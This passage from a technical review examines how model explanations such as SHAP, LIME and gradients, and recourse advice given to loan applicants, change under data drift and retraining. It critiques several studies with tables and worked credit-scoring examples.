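| Artificial, forest | Directional | 94.7 → 90.8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Artificial, XGBoost | Noise | 96.0 → 84.0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Artificial, XGBoost | Directional | 96.0 → 92.6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

On Communities and Crime, the directional shift hurt the models' performance and changed the rankings more than the noise did, so it may simply have been the stronger disturbance. The artificial data are more informative because the directional shift changed the rankings more even though it reduced performance by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 10 to 12 for the noise. Six shared features is close to chance, since two random lists of ten from 20 features share five on average. A larger change in the attributions therefore does not always mean a larger loss of performance.

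The other datasets cover reoffending, German credit applicants and US household spending. Averaged over all five datasets and both models, noise left 9.8 of the top ten features in the top ten and 8.1 in the same position, while the directional shift left 8.0 and 3.1. The directional shift moved more features than noise did in each of the ten comparisons.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that attributions can remain misleadingly stable while a model's performance collapses. In their clearest example, random noise lowered the forest's ROC-AUC on the artificial data by 10 points, but nine of its top ten features stayed in place. When the directional shift caused a similar loss on Communities and Crime, the attributions changed a lot.

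They attribute the stability to SHAP perturbing the data around each row and fitting a simple model there. That describes LIME better than the tree version of SHAP, which calculates attributions from the splits in the trees. Averaging absolute values over many rows is a more likely cause, because changes in individual attributions can cancel out.

Some of the reported scores are impossible. On Communities and Crime, XGBoost reportedly kept the same top five features with exactly four in their old positions, but then the fifth would have to be in its old position too. The top-three and top-ten scores in the table above are mathematically possible.

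### False positives behind a stable ranking

Zafar and colleagues also changed age and race in COMPAS, the dataset about reoffending, and compared a protected group with a privileged one. A false positive here is someone the forest wrongly predicted would reoffend.

| Group | Strength of drift | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Low | 37.8% → 44.5% | 63.9% → 63.1% |
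| Protected | High | 37.8% → 70.4% | 63.9% → 59.8% |
| Privileged | Low | 10.2% → 13.2% | 68.0% → 67.7% |
| Privileged | High | 10.2% → 36.2% | 68.0% → 63.6% |

Under high drift, the gap between the groups' false positive rates widened from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points, although the privileged group's rate rose more in relative terms. It more than tripled, while the protected group's nearly doubled. Many more people in both groups would have been wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend.

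Age was not among SHAP's top five features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only that list would have had no warning. Under Gaussian noise, the order of the top ten features stayed the same. However, the paper does not identify which perturbation produced the high drift. Under the directional shift, the forest kept the same top ten features but only four kept their positions, so the ranking may have changed when false positives rose sharply.

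Zafar and colleagues' ranking also hid a change in the forest's predictions, because it used absolute SHAP values and pooled the groups. The protected group's false positive rate rose by 33 points while its accuracy fell by only 4, so the forest must have predicted reoffending more often both for members who reoffended and for those who did not. With fixed reference data, higher scores mean a higher total of signed SHAP attributions, so averaging the signed attributions within each group would probably have revealed the change.

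### Size, refitting and false alarms

The directional shift probably changed the rankings more partly because it was larger. If the features are standardised, Gaussian noise moves each one by an average squared distance of 1. Multiplying by U moves it by

$$E[(U-1)^2] = 1.5^2 + \tfrac13 \approx 2.6$$

before the directional part adds another s². Zafar and colleagues give no values for s, but they chose it so that performance would fall substantially. Worse performance under this shift is therefore partly a result of the design.

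The size of the Gaussian noise is uncertain too. Noise of one standard deviation should be severe, yet on the household spending data it lowered the forest's ROC-AUC only from 87.00 to 86.99. Either the forest hardly used the numerical features, or the noise was tiny relative to their scale. Unless the perturbations are equal in size, the comparison cannot separate the effect of their structure from the effect of their size.

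Zafar and colleagues recommend adding a global surrogate, a decision tree trained to copy the model's predictions, because its top features changed more often than SHAP's. After the harmless noise was added to the spending data, the tree copying the forest kept only two of its top five features. But they trained a new tree on the changed rows, while the model that SHAP explained stayed the same, so part of the difference may come from the retraining.

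Decision trees are known to be unstable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) explains that a small change in the data can alter an early split and, with it, all the splits below. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) measured the effect by building 100 surrogate trees for a model of breast cancer data. The most common structure appeared in only 11% of the trees. That share rose to 94% with a procedure that generates more data until the choice of split is reliable.

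A control would fit several trees to different samples of unchanged rows and count how often their top features differ. A difference after drift would be a sign of drift only if it were larger than the difference in the control. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses this kind of control for a different question. It measures both the effect of grouping a numerical feature into ranges and each explainer's random variation on the same rows.

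The complete monitoring system, FMMO, has the same weakness. It combines four signals and recommends an audit if any one of them crosses its limit:

- The top features change.
- Their order changes.
- A drift detector finds a difference between old and new rows.
- The model's estimated performance, calculated from its own confidence, falls.

FMMO recommended an audit in all 22 combinations of data, model and change, including the noise that lowered the forest's performance by 0.01 points. The experiments included no unchanged data, so a system that always recommended an audit would have produced the same results. Combining signals makes false alarms more likely. If each of the four signals had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the system would raise one about 19% of the time. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose negative tests as future work.

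### Weakening one causal link

The perturbations discussed so far change the inputs but not how outcomes depend on them. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) instead changed that dependence by weakening a single causal relation in simulated data. They measured classifier performance, not the stability of explanations, but they also compared the results with SHAP rankings and with randomly shuffled values.

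Their data come from a survey on mental health in the technology industry. The classifiers, XGBoost and a random forest, predict whether a respondent has sought treatment. The method has six steps:

1. Work out which variables directly affect which others. An algorithm removes the link between two variables if they become independent once other variables are held fixed. The researchers add basic knowledge, for example that nothing in the survey causes a person's age.
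2. Fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes, with random variation added. Together these equations form a structural causal model.
3. Generate artificial respondents and check that they resemble the real ones.
4. Multiply the coefficient of one link by 1 + δ, so that δ = −0.35 makes the link 35% weaker.
5. Generate new respondents with the altered equation and test the unchanged classifier on them.
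6. Repeat with progressively weaker links until performance falls below a chosen limit. The value of δ at that point is the breaking point.

In the main scenario, employees whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek professional help and turn to self-help instead. Suppose the log-odds of treatment are −1 + 2 × interference, where interference is 0 or 1. Someone who reports interference then has a 73% chance of having sought treatment. If the link weakens by 35%, the coefficient falls from 2 to 1.3 and the chance drops to 57%. A classifier that still predicts treatment for everyone who reports interference is then wrong for 43% of them, up from 27%.

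Lafrance and colleagues measured this by precision, the share of people predicted to have sought treatment who actually had, and set the limit at 0.7. XGBoost's precision started at 0.78 and fell below the limit when the link was about 35% weaker. In 50 repetitions, the average breaking point was −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.21. They recommend treating the breaking point as an order of magnitude.

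In their step-by-step results, precision first dipped below 0.7 at δ = −0.15, was below it for three steps in a row starting at −0.275, and was back at 0.72 at −0.35. Each step used 500 artificial respondents, which gives precision a standard error of about 0.03, so exactly where precision crosses 0.7 is partly due to chance.

The choice of causal graph mattered less. Three other graphs, including one with a deliberately implausible link, gave breaking points between −0.30 and −0.40, all within the interval for the original graph. The simulation still assumes simple linear or logistic equations and no unmeasured common causes.

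### Silent monitors and the SHAP ranking

Lafrance and colleagues also ran several drift monitors on the inputs. Tests of the interference column found no change, and neither did a method for detecting changes in the relations between columns. A monitor of the largest difference in any column raised alarms at 14 of the 21 steps, but the alarms were unrelated to the strength of the drift.

The design guaranteed this failure because treatment is the last variable in the simulated causal chain. A change in how treatment arises cannot affect any input or alter a frozen classifier's attributions.

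A monitor with access to outcomes did detect the drift, but delays in receiving the outcomes postponed or prevented its first alarm. Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 new respondents per day. With immediate outcomes, the monitor raised its first alarm when the link was 15% weaker. With a one-week delay, the first alarm came when the link was 25% weaker. With a one-month delay, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

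To test whether SHAP identifies the links that matter, they repeated the experiment for the five features with the largest mean absolute attributions. Only work interference had a breaking point, at −0.28 in this run. The links from family history, care options, benefits and resources for seeking help could each weaken by 50% without precision falling below 0.7.

They conclude that SHAP cannot distinguish important features whose links are fragile from those whose links are not. The ranking alone cannot, but the size of the attributions gave a strong hint. Work interference had a mean absolute attribution of 2.06, six times the 0.34 for family history in second place. The experiment shows that a high rank is not enough to make a feature's link critical. It does not test whether someone who looked at the size of the attributions would miss a breaking point.

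### Weakened links and shuffled values

To compare this shift with noise, Lafrance and colleagues shuffled the interference values among a growing share of respondents. By the last step, precision had fallen to 0.55 under shuffling and 0.69 under the weakened link. They take this as evidence that random perturbation exaggerates the damage because it destroys correlations indiscriminately.

However, the two changes were not the same size. At the last step, every value had been shuffled, while the causal link still had half its strength. In a linear model with independent features, shuffling 30% of the values lowers the covariance between feature and outcome by 30%, as does weakening the link by 30%. It is therefore fairer to compare the same results at equal percentages, where they are much closer.

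| Link weakened by, or share of values shuffled | Precision, weakened link | Precision, shuffled values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The differences go in both directions, and most are within two standard errors. The match is only approximate because the survey features are correlated and the treatment equation is nonlinear. Even so, the large gap at the last step seems to come mostly from the amount of change, not from preserving causal structure.

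Shuffling changes people's attributions because it gives them other people's answers, whereas the weakened link changes nobody's attributions. Shuffling could therefore give a reasonable estimate of the loss of precision under this concept shift but misrepresent its effect on the explanations.

### Does noise predict the effect of real drift?

Only the study by Zafar and colleagues includes a real change over time that can be compared with both artificial changes. They trained models on data from the household spending survey for 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, without adding any noise. For the artificial changes, they mixed the years.

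| Change in the spending data | Forest: ROC-AUC | Forest: top 10 kept / in position | XGBoost: ROC-AUC | XGBoost: top 10 kept / in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 87.0 → 87.0 | 10 / 8 | 85.4 → 85.3 | 10 / 10 |
| Directional shift | 87.0 → 86.6 | 10 / 2 | 85.4 → 79.5 | 8 / 5 |
| Real data from 2020 | 85.9 → 84.5 | 10 / 8 | 85.6 → 82.9 | 10 / 2 |

Neither noise nor the directional shift was a reliable guide to the effect of the 2020 data on both models. For the forest, noise had exactly the same effect on the ranking as the 2020 data, while the directional shift had a much larger one. For XGBoost, noise left the ranking unchanged, but only two of the top ten features kept their positions in 2020. The directional shift came closer to the 2020 result for XGBoost, although it removed two features from the top ten that stayed there in 2020.

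One dataset and one unusual year cannot support a general conclusion. The 2020 rows also describe different households, so some of the reordering may be sampling variation, which is absent when the same rows are perturbed. Comparing two random samples from 2017 to 2019 would have shown how much reordering sampling variation alone produces.

The XGBoost result still shows that a good noise score does not, in general, guarantee stability under drift. But a structured shift is not always the harder test. In the savings example, noise exposed a wrong explanation that raising both features together left hidden, and in the artificial data of Zafar and colleagues, noise harmed performance more than the structured shift did. A directional shift can also be as unlike the coming drift as noise is, particularly if a researcher multiplies every feature by a random factor. No perturbation of the inputs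 can simulate pure concept shift, because a frozen model's explanations stay the same while its predictions become wrong.

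## Explanations before and after a model is retrained

Lenders usually respond to concept shift by retraining the model on newer data. The new model can learn the changed relation, but its explanations differ from the old model's, even for people whose data stay the same.

Suppose a lender uses the first loan model, score = 300 + 4 × income − 5 × debt, and approves scores of at least 420. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 scores 400. She can't repay her debt early, so the lender tells her to raise her income by 5, which would raise her score to 420. By the time she does, the lender has retrained the model on recent loans, and the score is now 350 + 3 × income − 6 × debt. A typical past applicant still scores 410, but she scores 395, and the lender refuses her again.

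Her attributions have changed for two reasons. With a for a weight and μ for a reference average,

$$\Delta\phi_j = \underbrace{a_j\,\Delta(x_j-\mu_j)}_{\text{row and reference data}} + \underbrace{\Delta a_j\,(x'_j-\mu'_j)}_{\text{retraining}}$$

where the primes mark values after the change. Her raise adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the income attribution, and retraining takes away 1 × 15, so it moves from +40 to +45. Her debt attribution falls from −50 to −60 entirely because of retraining. A test on a frozen model can only measure the first term.

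### From a shifted dataset to new parameters

Meyer and colleagues derived a limit on how much retraining can change a neural network's explanations. They considered fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train an existing model on slightly shifted data. The explanation is the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights.

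They first limit how far the parameters θ can move. Their distance d between two datasets pairs each old row with a new one so that the paired rows are as close as possible, much like the Wasserstein distance. Training includes weight decay, which adds γ‖θ‖² to the loss. The bound is then

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

where L limits how fast the old model's loss changes as a row moves. The argument has two parts. Moving the data by d raises the old model's loss by at most L × d. Weight decay makes the loss rise at least as fast as γ times the squared distance from the new best parameters, so the old parameters cannot be very far from them. The constant C covers any difference between the best losses on the two datasets. Ten times more weight decay shrinks the main term by a factor of about 3.2.

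The distance uses only feature values, so the bound as stated gives no protection against concept shift, in which the outcomes change for the same features. If the new records contain the same applicants with every repayment and default swapped, the distance is 0. The best achievable loss is also unchanged, so C is 0 and the bound implies that the parameters cannot change, but every weight of a logistic regression would change sign. The proof in the appendix compares complete records, which could fix this problem, but the distance in the definition compares only features.

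The distance also doesn't depend on the direction in which rows move. For example, the lender might have lost 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four past borrowers with debts of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 0.1. If every debt rises by 1 and the losses stay the same, the rows move by 1 on average and the slope remains 0.1. If the two smaller debts fall by 1 and the two larger ones rise by 1, the rows again move by 1 on average, but the slope drops to 0.092.

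The second step goes from parameters to gradients. The average gradient change is at most a constant K times the parameter change. K is 1 for a linear model. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed features, Meyer and colleagues show that

$$K \le \text{average } \|\theta\| + \beta \times \text{path norm}$$

The path norm measures the combined strength of all routes from the inputs to the output, and β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU activation has a sharp corner at zero, so it has no finite β. Softplus is a version of ReLU with a rounded corner. The theory therefore suggests stronger weight decay and a smoother activation as remedies.

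### Noisy training data and later years

Meyer and colleagues tested both remedies on networks with five layers of 50 units. For the HELOC credit-line data and Adult, they added Gaussian noise to every training row and trained a new model. Unlike the usual random-noise test, this changes the model and leaves the explained rows unchanged. To test a temporal shift, they used World Health Organization (WHO) data to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. They trained the first model on data from before 2012 and the second on the full dataset.

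The WHO results for models retrained from scratch were as follows. Both softplus models used a weight decay of 0.001.

| Model | Parameter change | Gradient change | New model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 92.5% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 93.2% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 92.6% |

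Both remedies reduced the changes but lowered accuracy by about one point. Fine-tuning the first model, instead of retraining it, cut the parameter change to 1.53 but the gradient change only to 0.122. The two procedures also used different training lengths and learning rates, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

Stronger weight decay reduced gradient change by 98%, but this exaggerates the benefit because weight decay shrinks the gradients, and small gradients can only differ by small amounts. Sign agreement, which does not depend on magnitude, improved less, from 0.56 to 0.67 for SHAP and from 0.59 to 0.70 for LIME.

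The choice of explanation method made a larger difference. The next table gives sign agreement for the top five features, using ReLU models with a weight decay of 0.001 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Method | WHO, later years added | HELOC, noise | Adult, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
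| Kernel SHAP | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

On the WHO data, Kernel SHAP kept about three of its top five features with the same sign, while SmoothGrad kept nearly all five of its own. The complete list of five, signs included, stayed the same for 90% of rows with SmoothGrad but only 5% with Kernel SHAP. The high scores on Adult mean less because that dataset has only six features, so any two top-five lists share at least four.

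Retraining alone cannot account for the gap, since all the methods explained the same models. Kernel SHAP's random sampling may contribute, but Meyer and colleagues do not report how much its results differ between two runs on one model. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, which could hide real differences between the models as well as meaningless ones. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper about medical images, argues that every claim of stability should name the attribution method, advice that also applies to tabular data.

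Kernel SHAP's lower score on the WHO data doesn't show that a shift over time is worse than noise. The datasets have different features and outcomes, and there are no noise results for the WHO data. The full WHO dataset also includes all the data from before 2012, so the second model was trained on every old row again, which probably limited the change, whereas the noise altered every training row. The theoretical distance can't be used to compare the two shifts either, because it requires datasets with equal numbers of rows. A fair comparison would use one table, with equally large samples from before and after 2012, and add noise of matching size to the earlier sample.

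### Retrained tree ensembles

The bound does not cover trees, so Meyer and colleagues tested them on HELOC with noise. Random forests generally kept their explanations better than single trees. Shallower trees were more stable under weak noise, but not consistently under strong noise. For XGBoost, more regularisation made SHAP more stable, while the results for LIME were erratic and sometimes improved as noise increased. Meyer and colleagues left out the WHO data because a single comparison between trees was too noisy.

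*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) offers a reason why retraining reorders SHAP rankings in boosted ensembles. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. If income and credit limit carry almost the same information, whichever is used first removes most of the errors that the other could have corrected. A slight difference in the data can determine which feature is used first. The ranking then changes a lot, although the predictions may hardly change.

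For this reason, stable predictions don't guarantee stable attributions. In *Stable Update of Regression Trees*, Blørstad, Lunde and Blaser (2024) discourage a single tree from changing its predictions when it learns from new data, to a degree that depends on the old tree's uncertainty about each row. Their updates were more stable and predicted about as well or better, but they aimed to stabilize predictions rather than attributions. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) points out that the only existing measure of how well explanations carry over between versions relies on SHAP. An extension covers gradient-boosted ensembles but does not suit small trees whose rules people read directly.

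### How often advice fails

The applicant needed to know what would get her the loan, and attributions don't directly show that. Researchers call advice on what to change to get a different decision "recourse", and they call it valid if following it produces that decision.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often retraining invalidates such advice. They trained a model on old data and generated advice for everyone it refused. They then trained the same type of model on new data and checked whether the new model would accept people who had followed the advice. The table gives the share of advice that failed for a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change.

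| Model | Bail, 1978 → 1980 | Students, Jordan → Kuwait | German credit, original → corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

On the bail data, advice from tree ensembles almost always still worked after retraining, while advice from the linear models almost always failed. Both ensembles were at least 99% accurate in both years, so they had probably learned a nearly fixed rule. But advice from logistic regression failed even though that model was about 95% accurate. The pattern reversed on the German credit data, so no type of model gave reliable advice on every dataset. The student results come from tables of only 129 and 122 people.

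Cheap advice is fragile because it takes people only just past the decision boundary. For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ against applicants, Rawal and colleagues derive a failure rate of

$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the boundary moves by half that average, 39% of the advice fails, and if it moves by the whole average, 63% does. The formula assumes that the search for advice has a constant chance of stopping at each step beyond the boundary. The applicant's advice had no overshoot at all, so even a slightly stricter model would have refused her.

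In a separate simulation, Rawal and colleagues changed only the averages of two features and kept the rule linking the features to the outcome fixed. Raising the averages invalidated more and more of the advice, but lowering them left it intact.

### What durable advice costs

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed ROAR, a method that prepares for the update. It looks for advice x″ that works even for the least favourable model within a set of plausible changes Δ:

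$$x'' = \arg\min_{x''}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\bigl(M_\delta(x''),1\bigr) + \lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

Here ℓ penalises a refusal by the changed model M_δ, and c is the applicant's effort. Suppose the lender expects each weight in the loan model to change by at most 1 while the typical applicant keeps a score of 410. In the worst case, the weights become 3 for income and −6 for debt, and the applicant needs an income of 63.3, an increase of 13.3 instead of 5. That advice would still have worked after the update, but if the model had stayed the same, more than half of her effort would have been unnecessary.

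Upadhyay and colleagues tested three kinds of shift, using records of small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012, records of students at two Portuguese schools, and the corrected German credit data. The table compares ROAR with the closest-change method. Cost is the total change across features.

| Shift | Model | Closest change: still valid (cost) | ROAR: still valid (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
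| Loans over time | Logistic regression | 31% (3.57) | 98% (3.14) |
| Loans over time | Neural network | 52% (3.78) | 97% (4.90) |
| Between schools | Logistic regression | 29% (8.37) | 67% (10.88) |
| Between schools | Neural network | 48% (10.09) | 97% (21.05) |
| Data correction | Logistic regression | 54% (1.02) | 94% (3.13) |
| Data correction | Neural network | 47% (0.55) | 72% (1.83) |

In five of the six comparisons, ROAR's advice required 1.3 to 3.3 times as much change. For loans scored by logistic regression, it required less change and was still far more likely to work after retraining, so what people change can matter as much as how much they change. Another standard method's advice for these loans required even less change (1.50), but only 16% of it still worked after retraining.

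The failure rates are uncertain. For logistic regression on the corrected German data, closest-change advice failed in 46% of cases here but in only 4% in the study by Rawal and colleagues. Both studies used the same kind of shift and model, so the difference must come from details of the set-up.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to ROAR. According to *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), it changes at least half of all features, and its advice requires up to 30 times as much change as the paper's own method. With neural networks, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) found that ROAR changed all 20 features of a credit table. They also tested seven robust methods on a neural network with the German correction. The share of advice that worked both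 before and after the update ranged from 34% to 100% across the methods, and was 68% for ROAR. The method that reached 100% produced no valid advice for a network trained on COMPAS.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that ROAR added a much smaller extra distance. On HELOC, its advice went only 10% further than closest-change advice and worked for 86% of requests on average after an update, compared with 52% for closest-change advice. The extra distance evidently depends a lot on tuning. Another method, RobX, reached nearly 100%, but its advice went 2.2 times as far as closest-change advice.

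They tested the same advice against eight kinds of model change. Small random changes to a network's parameters altered 0.95% of its predictions, while retraining on a random resample of the data altered 4.9%. Guarantees against small parameter changes therefore offer little assurance that advice will stay valid after retraining. On breast cancer data, one method with such a guarantee kept 94% of its advice valid under small parameter changes but only 11% when training began from a different random starting point.

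RobX, which held up best across all eight changes, uses a form of random-noise test to select advice. It adds Gaussian noise to a proposed row and accepts the row only if the current model still predicts the desired outcome for the noisy copies with high confidence. Input noise can therefore help identify advice that survives ordinary retraining. It is unclear whether this works under drift, because none of the eight changes was a dated or directional shift. Kostrzewa and Zięba also tested only neural networks, because two of their methods require them. For random forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work by Forel and colleagues that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that advice stays valid despite the randomness of retraining.

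### Advice that expires without retraining

Advice can also fail when the model doesn't change. If the applicant raises her income by 5 while higher interest adds 2 to her debt, she scores 410 under the old model and still misses the cut-off. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studied this case by keeping the classifier fixed and letting people's features follow a trend.

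They show that a fixed safety margin cannot solve the problem, because some trend will eventually exceed any margin. Their alternative method forecasts a person's features at the time the advice takes effect, then looks for advice that works across the forecast range. On loan data with simulated trends, 78% to 92% of the advice from standard methods was valid at time step 50, but only 7% to 39% was valid at step 100. The forecasting method reached 72% at step 100, although results varied widely between runs. On COMPAS, it did worse than one standard method, 78% against 87%, because its forecasts underestimated the trend.

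De Toni and colleagues also limit the combined effect of drifting features and a changing linear classifier. Their published bound leaves out the size of the weights in the term for features, so it can be too low. If a weight stays at 4 and income rises by 1, the output changes by 4, but the bound allows only 1. The standard inequality is

$$|\beta'\!\cdot x'-\beta\cdot x| \le \|x'\|\,\|\beta'-\beta\| + \|\beta\|\,\|x'-x\|$$

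with β for the old weights and β′ for the new ones. Advice that protects against only one of the two terms can still fail through the other.

People who follow advice can contribute to the next change in the data. If a lender favours applicants with a savings account and advises every rejected applicant to open one, having an account will soon become a weaker predictor of repayment. A model retrained on these applicants may give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes that anyone the old model accepts after they follow the advice should also be accepted by a model retrained on data that include such people, however many there are.

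### Whether explanations should stay the same

Some changes in explanations after retraining serve no purpose. If two models predict equally well but one relies on income and the other on a correlated feature, switching between them disrupts people's plans without improving any decision. Smoother models, fine-tuning and careful updates can reduce such changes.

The case is different when the relation between features and outcome has changed. In the earlier example, the true effect of debt doubles from −0.6 to −1.2, and keeping the old weights adds 0.36 to the mean squared error. Full retraining removes this error and doubles debt's attributions. If the lender adds a penalty on moving away from the old weights that counts as much as the prediction error, the new weight is −0.9, the attributions change half as much, and an extra error of 0.09 remains. The same penalty would also halve a meaningless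 change caused by an unusual sample, so it makes explanations more stable whether or not the relation has really changed.

The index that Sengupta and colleagues apply to successive models has the same weakness because it rewards stability alone. It rises whenever attributions change less, whether or not the model needed to change. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes a better test, comparing the change in attributions with the change in the model's outputs. Even a perfect match only shows that the explanation follows the model, so the lender still needs recent outcomes to check that the update was justified. An outdated explanation can also remain useful for a time. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), explanations from an old fraud model retained 72% to 77% of the effect of the newer model's own explanations.

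ROAR and similar methods place the burden of future updates on applicants, who have to do more than the current model requires. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that developers should take on more of this burden. Several models often fit new data about equally well, and a developer can choose the one that keeps the most earlier advice valid. For the applicant, that could mean a model that still approves an income of 55 with a debt of 20. If such borrowers now default much more often, however, there may be no accurate model that approves her. The lender then has to choose between rejecting her despite its earlier advice and making a loan it expects to lose money on.

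## Explanations followed through dated records

Researchers can study how ordinary drift affects explanations by putting real records in date order, training a model on the earlier ones and explaining its predictions in each later period. They don't have to choose the form or size of the shift, but they also don't know exactly what changed.

### A fraud detector in four later windows

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, by Samuel Ozechi, uses about 590,000 online card transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, which covers roughly six months. The first 60% are the training data, and the rest form four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each.

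The model is an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual transactions without using fraud labels. Each of its trees splits the data at random values of random features. An unusual transaction ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through the trees and credits the feature used at each split with

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{training rows before the split}}{\text{training rows on the transaction's side after it}}$$

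If a split on the amount separates 2 of 200 transactions from the rest, the amount gets a credit of 100 for each of those two and about 1 for each of the others. ExIFFI adds up the credits over all trees and scales them to sum to one.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced each transaction's top five features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in its anomaly score. The last column of the table, discussed below, covers updated forests.

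| Window | Fraud rate | Features whose distribution changed significantly | Score change, frozen forest | Effect of old explanations on updated forests, relative to the forests' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | 54% | 3.49% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.49% | 70% | 3.37% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.13% | 61% | 3.27% | 77% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 65% | 3.17% | 72% |

The frozen forest's feature rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows, while fidelity fell by 9.1% from the first window to the last. Ozechi concludes that fidelity declines under covariate shift even when rankings are fairly stable, and needs separate monitoring.

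Because the forest is frozen and the medians are fixed, a given transaction always has the same score and explanation, and therefore the same fidelity. Average fidelity can fall only because the later windows contain different transactions, whose scores depend less on their top five features.

Forests trained on later data show the same pattern. One was trained only on the fourth window, yet its score change was 3.06% in the first window and 2.89% in the fourth. If explanations lost fidelity because the data had moved away from what the model learned, this forest's explanations should have been most faithful in the fourth window. Explanations in that window are slightly less faithful, but the cause seems to be the transactions in it rather than the age of the model.

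### Whether fraud itself changed

Ozechi attributes the fall to covariate shift because two tests found no concept shift. The significance tests in the table use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature's old and new values. Covariate shift did occur, with a gap of up to 22.5 percentage points, but many of the changes may be tiny because a gap of 0.6 points is significant in samples this large.

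The first test for concept shift compared the ROC-AUC of a random forest trained to predict fraud in the training period with its ROC-AUC in each window. It fell in only one window, by 0.004. However, ROC-AUC depends only on how the model ranks transactions, so it would hardly change if every kind of transaction became twice as likely to be fraudulent.

In the second test, a classifier learned to tell whether a transaction came from the training period or a later window, first from the features alone and then with the fraud label added. If transactions with the same features had become more or less likely to be fraudulent, adding the label should have raised accuracy, but it stayed at about 70%.

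This test had little chance of detecting a change, because fewer than 5% of the transactions are fraudulent. Even if using the label had corrected every mistake on the fraudulent transactions, accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. With randomly shuffled labels, the average change reached half a point in one window.

The fraud rate also changed. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, splits the same data at the same point and counts 11,988 frauds in the training period, a rate of 3.4%. The rate then rose to 4.3% in the first window and fell to 3.1% in the third. Like changes in default rates, these changes can come from covariate shift or concept shift, and the tests are too weak to establish that P(Y|X) stayed the same.

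### Old explanations for an updated forest

Ozechi also tested whether explanations from the original forest still apply after an update. The test replaced the five features that the original forest ranked highest for a transaction with medians, then scored the result with the updated forest. Replacing these features changed the score by 2.7% to 3.0%, compared with 3.6% to 4.1% for the updated forest's top five and about 0.2% for five random features. The old top five therefore had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new top five, with no trend over the four windows.

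The paper's methods section describes the updated forests as each trained on a single window, but its results section describes them as trained on all the data up to a window. The single-window forests had score changes of only 2.9% to 3.3% on their own windows, so the higher baseline evidently comes from a different set of forests.

A more serious problem is that drift may not have caused the gap. Isolation Forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on the same transactions give somewhat different explanations. The study doesn't compare two such forests. If explanations transferred between two forests from the training period also kept about 75% of the effect, drift would explain none of the gap.

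The lack of a trend makes this more likely. If each updated forest was trained on all the data so far, data added after the original training made up 14% of the first forest's data and 40% of the last one's. A gap caused by new data should therefore have widened, but it stayed about the same. Either way, the advice to generate new explanations after each update is sound, because an explanation should describe the model that made the decision.

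### Steady rankings on shifted loans

Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, found much steadier rankings in loans from Lending Club, a US lending company. Tiwari used an XGBoost model trained on loans from 2007 to 2016 and, without retraining it, ranked its 18 features by mean absolute SHAP value on loans from 2017 and again on loans from 2018. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.996, which means that only two pairs of adjacent features swapped places.

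The inputs had shifted considerably by then. Tiwari measured this with the population stability index, or PSI, which divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of old rows in each bin, p, with the share of new rows, q:

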